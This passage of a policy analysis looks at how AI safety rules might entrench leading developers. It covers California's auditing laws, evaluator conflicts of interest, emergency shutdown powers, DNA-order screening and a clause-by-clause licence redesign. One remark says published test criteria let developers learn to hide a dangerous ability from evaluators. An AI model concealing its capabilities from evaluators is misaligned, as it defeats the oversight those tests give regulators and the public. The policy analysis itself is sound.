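Nvidia's influence on American export policy is better documented than anything in the case against Anthropic. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for months against the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and in December 2025 the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. None had shipped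 by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments.

Nvidia sought the change, which freed the company from a rule that had bound it. The third question barely applies, because Nvidia gained sales rather than an advantage over rivals. Opinions differ on the fourth. Huang's supporters say that selling chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while members of both parties in Congress want to make the restrictions tighter and permanent. If those members are right about the danger, this is capture by weakening, the kind that the experts in Wei's study feared most.

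## Designs meant to limit entrenchment

Weakening a rule spares newcomers the cost of complying but also gives up protection against misuse. Several designs try to keep most of that protection while making one of the critics' four premises false. The premises are that the rule burdens developers unequally, that it leaves fewer of them, that power becomes more concentrated as a result, and that the misuse prevented does not outweigh this concentration. In principle, making one premise false is enough to defeat the critics' argument, but every design has drawbacks, usually including some loss of protection.

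### Lowering the cost for small developers

The simplest remedy is to exempt all but the largest firms, as the laws in California, New York and Illinois do through their compute and revenue tests. An exempt firm pays nothing to comply, but it may still build a dangerous model, and this becomes more likely as training gets cheaper. The exemption can also discourage growth. Many French labour rules apply only to firms with at least 50 employees, and economists have found an unusually large number of French firms with 49.

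Standard forms lower K without exempting anyone. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models includes a documentation form, so companies do not have to work out what the regulator wants. This reduces uncertainty, but German app developers complained far more often of administrative burdens after the GDPR, and filling in a form is still a burden. Forms also go out of date. A form that covers only training computation will miss what a model can do when users devote more computation to each answer.

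Developers can also save money when several jurisdictions accept the same audit. California's AI auditing law, SB 813 (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), requires the state to accept, as far as practicable, reports that a company prepared for similar requirements elsewhere. If ten states accepted the same $200,000 audit, a developer would save $1.8 million compared with buying one for each state. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) describes this as a significant saving for organisations that have already invested in rigorous audits. Start-ups usually haven't, so the clause at first helps established companies more.

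Governments can also pay for tests, as Britain and the United States did when AISI and CAISI examined GLM-5.2. If a test costs $200,000, testing 50 small developers' models a year would cost the public $10 million and the developers nothing. Developers might have to wait, though, if the public laboratory has few staff. The laboratory would also need hardware and access, and Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* points out that private companies control most of the data and computing power that outside auditors require. Public testing shows a government every new capability before the public sees it, which helps defenders but widens the state's own lead.

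Public computing lowers the training cost T as well as K. California plans a public cloud, CalCompute, meant to give fairer access to AI. In November 2026 a panel convened by Governor Newsom suggested paying for it with a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

For illustration, if six companies each spent $20 million a year on audits and the surcharge were 10 per cent, CalCompute would receive $12 million. At an assumed $2.50 an hour per chip, that would rent about 550 chips for a year. Running at full speed, they would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, less than 2 per cent of a frontier training run of 10²⁷ FLOP. University researchers could do a great deal with that, but it would not produce a rival to OpenAI. The surcharge would also make audits more expensive,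 even though the state wants companies to buy them. And a public cloud has to check its own customers, or it becomes a cheap source of computing for the people the other controls are meant to stop.

### Private evaluators in place of one regulator

A single licensing office can keep newcomers out by being slow. In 2019 the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" as an alternative. The government would set required outcomes, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private firms to check whether developers meet them. A developer stuck in one firm's queue could go to another.

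*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, which Dean Ball wrote before he joined OpenAI, proposes a voluntary certification scheme. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that its customers do with its models. Certifiers would compete on cost, methods and technical standards. Start-ups could ignore the scheme, and it would have no fixed threshold that gradually draws small firms in.

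The protection is worth more to a large company, however. In the earlier example of liability for open-weight models, lawsuits cost a large company an expected $1 million a year and a small one $50,000. If certification costs $200,000, the large company gains $800,000 by joining and the small one loses $150,000. Hospitals and insurers might then ask suppliers for the certificate, and the small company would have to buy it despite the loss. Victims of misuse would also lose the chance to sue a certified developer, so the certifiers would have to enforce the precautions that the threat of a lawsuit now encourages.

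Certifiers may also compete by being lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave many of those securities top ratings. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, chiefly government oversight of the certifiers, but the government must then be able to tell good evaluations from bad ones.

Quality is hard to judge at present. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, thinks evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex. If neither officials nor customers can judge quality, they will go by price instead.

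### What California enacted

California passed the first American laws on who may audit AI when Newsom signed SB 813 and its companion, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. Fathom, an organisation where Ball had been a fellow, sponsored SB 813, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

SB 813 lets the state designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". It doesn't require developers to hire one, and it gives them less protection than Ball wanted. If someone sues over harm done by a model, the developer's qualifying audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, courts may treat the audit as a mitigating factor, but the wording's exact meaning is unclear. The legal benefit of a voluntary audit is therefore uncertain, and an unfavourable report might help the person suing.

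According to the committee's analysis, the June draft created a seven-member commission to set standards, with one seat reserved for a business with fewer than 100 workers. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could have the expertise for every field that uses AI. The final law has no commission. Instead, a state agency runs the scheme with working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency consults start-ups "as appropriate". The change brings in more expertise, but it also guarantees AI companies a place in the working groups and removes the small firm's reserved seat.

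AB 1405 regulates the auditors. From 2029 nobody may sell an audit of compliance with Californian AI law without registering, although Newsom has since ordered the state to open the register earlier. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains these main rules:

- An auditor may not audit its own work, or take a job if an interest or relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence.
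- Nobody may audit a company where they had material responsibility for the same subject in the past 12 months.
- Auditors may not look for a job with the company while working on its audit.
- The report must describe what the auditor could not assess, and any gaps in access or evidence.
- Before striking an auditor off the register, the state must give reasons in writing and a chance to respond.

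An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version dropped that rule, so an auditor can sign a favourable report and apply for a job at the company days later. Licensed accountants meet the independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards, so large accounting firms can qualify more easily than a new research group. The report goes to the audited company, and the law does not require the company to publish it.

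OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, warned that they would make regulation more fragmented, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Neither law obliges a developer to do anything, so OpenAI's support is weak evidence of its motives, and the laws are unlikely to entrench anyone or prevent much misuse until another law makes audits compulsory. Illinois will do that for its largest developers from 2028, and the Californian panel wants mandatory independent testing too.

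### Who pays and chooses the evaluator

Evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, called this a possible conflict of interest. Rif Saurous of METR told the California Senate that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies.

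SB 813 forbids an auditor to accept a fee that depends on the result, but the auditor's next contract can still depend on it. Suppose that an evaluator has three clients, each paying $4 million a year, and that a harsh report lowers the chance of a renewal from 90 per cent to 50 per cent. The report then costs the evaluator an expected $1.6 million, or 13 per cent of its yearly income, even though no contract ties payment to the result. Accounting firms can lose a client more easily because they have thousands, while an evaluator of frontier models has only a handful of developers to work for.

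In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) cite Arthur Andersen, which ignored signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees. They add that evaluators often recruit from AI companies, so some of their staff may still hold shares in those companies that they cannot yet sell.

The best evidence on a remedy comes from pollution control. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Those auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others re-measure a sample.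 These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less. The reforms were introduced together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, and re-measuring a factory's emissions is much easier than re-testing a language model. Still, the experiment tested reforms to the same arrangement that AI evaluators now work under, in which the company being assessed chooses and pays its assessor.

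| Arrangement | Where it exists or who proposes it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses and pays | SB 813 allows it | The evaluator wants the next contract |
| The developer pays and the state assigns | The Californian panel asks the state to consider it | Officials send the harshest evaluator to a company they dislike |
| A common fund or the government pays | Anthropic's June 2026 framework suggests it | Contributors press for a smaller budget, and someone still has to choose |
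| The government does the testing | CAISI, AISI | The same state tests the models, buys them and may want their dangerous abilities |

Assignment by lot from a licensed list, as in Gujarat, avoids the favouritism in the second arrangement. The list must be long enough to draw from, but few organisations can test a frontier model well.

Hot Air makes a more specific charge against Anthropic, that the company's associates have personal and financial ties to the evaluators, but it has not shown that any evaluator softened a finding. AB 1405's independence rule offers a way to sort such ties. It covers any "financial, business, employment, or other interest or relationship" likely to impair judgement, so an evaluator whose lead auditor was married to an executive of the audited company would probably fail it. A shared donor is a harder case because a foundation that funds an evaluator may own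 nothing in the AI company, while the person behind the foundation holds shares in it.

Auditors do not have to list their donors in the register, so it will not settle the matter. Designated verification organisations must report funding changes relevant to their independence, but only to the state agency and the legislature, and they may redact parts of the report. Requiring every evaluator to publish its donors, contracts and staff shareholdings would cost little and would let outsiders check the charge.

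Independent auditors can also do little without access to the developers they audit. CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. AB 1405 protects an auditor's staff who report the auditor's misconduct, but not a developer's staff who talk to auditors. Newsom's panel would extend California's existing protection for AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees.

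### Checks on the people in control

These arrangements do little about abuse by those in control unless the evaluators also examine models that only the company uses. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the panel's proposals, which would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing they devote to automating AI research. That would show when a company was pulling ahead in private, but not what its staff were doing with the model.

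Testing internal models makes them less secure, because each evaluator with access is another person from whom a spy could steal them. If each of 20 outside evaluators independently had a 0.5 per cent yearly chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be almost 10 per cent.

A government veto needs its own checks. The panel recommends a power to order an immediate shutdown, with limits that the June 2026 directive to Anthropic lacked. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the system. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that works and lift the order once the danger had passed. The developer could ask a court to suspend the order, but it would stay in force in the meantime. The state's emergency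 office would have to investigate afterwards.

Anthropic's draft federal bill would require officials to go to a judge before acting against a model. That protects a company from a vindictive official, but a model that is already attacking networks could do a lot of damage before a hearing. It seems better to let officials act first in emergencies and justify the action within a fixed number of days, while still requiring the hearing first for a model that hasn't been released.

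Publishing the criteria for a veto lets a newcomer estimate K and helps a court recognise an arbitrary refusal. It also helps developers prepare for the tests, including by learning how to hide a dangerous ability. Driving examiners handle a similar problem by publishing what the test covers but not the route. Private gatekeepers could do the same. A security firm that Anthropic or Google turns away could appeal to someone outside the company, who would learn the detailed reasons even if the firm did not.

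Deadlines limit the harm from delay, but they can make examiners careless. A 2008 study by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later than other drugs. The FDA disputed the data, but the finding is at least plausible, since an official who runs out of time has to decide on the evidence available.

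Expiry dates force legislators to review a power. This matters for AI because, as GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains, acting too early may entrench ineffective policies and acting too late may leave people exposed. Expiry dates have a poor record, however. When Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it set 16 surveillance provisions to expire, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. An expiry date works better if the law also requires evidence before that date, such as how many releases the authority blocked and how many of the blocked abilities became available elsewhere within a year.

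Limits on what governments do with AI are the most direct check on their power. A statute is sturdier than a supplier's terms of use, since the Pentagon treated one supplier's terms as grounds for excluding it. The EU AI Act forbids governments as well as companies from some practices, including scoring people by their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. But the act does not apply to military, defence or national security purposes, where unchecked power would be most dangerous. To regulate those uses, legislators would need to require secret logs that a court or a parliamentary committee can inspect. Keeping these logs would slow some intelligence and defence work, and might deter officials from attempting an operation because they would have to record it.

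Competition enforcement addresses causes of concentration unrelated to safety rules. In September 2025 an American judge barred Google from exclusive deals to distribute its search engine, browser and Gemini app. The ruling eases one of the barriers newcomers face without weakening protection against misuse. But the government had filed the case in October 2020, almost five years earlier, and an AI model is out of date in about a year. Forcing a company to license its strongest model to rivals would work faster, but it would also spread any dangerous abilities the model has.

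### Acting on the harm instead of the model

A rule that restricts something other than the model can cost AI developers nothing. Anyone who wants to make a virus from a digital design needs physical DNA, and usually orders it. Many of the largest suppliers have voluntarily screened orders for dangerous sequences since 2009. The California governor's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) mentions several apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create biological weapons, so DNA orders are worth screening.

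Screening DNA orders works whichever AI model an attacker used, including a downloaded one, but it misses some dangerous orders. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped them disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. A legal duty to screen would prevent many of these failures, but the cost would fall disproportionately on small suppliers, and attackers could still bypass suppliers by making DNA on a benchtop machine. Cyberattacks have no physical step to control, so no comparable safeguard exists for them.

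For software flaws the gentler design is early access for defenders, with a published date for general release. Anthropic gave defenders Mythos first but set no date. Suppose that defenders find 10,000 flaws on the first day and repair half of those remaining every two months. The share left after t months is

0.5^(t ÷ 2)

They repair about 2,900 flaws in the first month but only about 520 in the sixth, which leaves an eighth of the original total. The burden of keeping everyone else out stays about the same each month, and by the sixth an open-weight model may have caught up. Under these assumptions, it makes sense to lift the restriction on a date set four to six months ahead rather than make it permanent. The drawback is that attackers can also prepare for that date, and owners who never install updates will be no safer than before.

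Developers can also release open weights in stages. OpenAI published four versions of GPT-2 between February and November 2019, each larger than the last, and found no strong evidence of misuse when it checked between releases. Staging gives people time to find a dangerous ability while the developer can still hold back the next version. But it depends on keeping the early stages closed. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone posted the weights online within about a week.

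Stronger defences across society almost completely avoid entrenching leading developers, because the public pays for them and no developer has to ask permission. Installing security fixes sooner after their release would have made the $1,000 Firefox attacks useless, whoever built the model. Vaccines that can be ready in months would do the same to attacks with some pathogens. Such defences take years to build, so they can replace restrictions only gradually, and nobody has yet shown that they would stop the worst biological threats.

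### Redesigning a licence clause by clause

A simple licensing law might forbid the release of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP until an authority approves it, which takes about 90 days. The developer hires the evaluator, and the authority keeps its criteria secret and need not explain a refusal. The law exempts internal and government use, and never expires. Each of these provisions has an alternative that would entrench leading developers less.

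| Clause | Redesign | Protection against misuse given up |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs permission | Companies that spend over $500 million a year on AI computing, plus any developer whose model shows a listed ability in public tests | A small developer's first dangerous model |
| Approval | Release after 30 days unless the authority objects, with one 30-day extension | Models that nobody has time to test |
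| Criteria | Published abilities and limits, secret test questions | Dangers that nobody listed |
| Evaluator | Drawn by lot from a licensed list and paid from a levy on covered companies | Familiarity with the developer's systems |
| Refusal | Written reasons, a hearing within 14 days, and a 90-day limit unless a judge renews it | Models whose danger is real but hard to prove |
| Internal use | The same tests before staff start using a new model | None against outsiders, apart from the extra risk of leaks |
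| Government use | The same tests, and a log that a court can inspect | Some speed in defending networks |
| Open weights | Monitored access for 60 days, then publication if the model passes without its safeguards | Any control after publication |
| Duration | Three years | Everything, if legislators fail to renew it |

The spending test replaces the fixed compute line, which misses a growing number of dangerous models as training takes less compute. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) instead keeps the 10²⁶ line and counts later fine-tuning towards it. That catches large models that improve after their first training run but still misses efficient ones. The weakness of the spending-test redesign is that a small developer could publish a model's weights before anyone has tested it.

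The 30-day limit is the change that matters most to a newcomer. The start-up in the earlier example, which ran out of money during a 90-day wait, would survive under the redesign. It would spend $40 million of its $100 million, or $80 million if the authority used its extension.

The limit also lets some models through untested. Suppose that 12 models arrive each quarter, that the authority can test eight, and that one in 40 is dangerous. Four models a quarter would then be released untested, including about one dangerous model every two and a half years. Under the old clause those four would have waited, dangerous or not. Testing the most capable models first would reduce the risk, as would hiring more examiners, which the levy could pay for.

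A shorter wait also gives defenders less time. If vetted defenders have the model during the wait and repair half of the remaining flaws every two months, 35 per cent of the flaws remain after 90 days and 71 per cent after 30. Attackers would therefore find twice as many open after the shorter wait. A further clause could make up most of the difference by letting the authority restrict sales to vetted customers for up to 60 more days if a model exceeds a listed limit for cyberattack. The start-up would then have some income while it waited, but from far fewer customers, and it would depend on the authority to vet them quickly.
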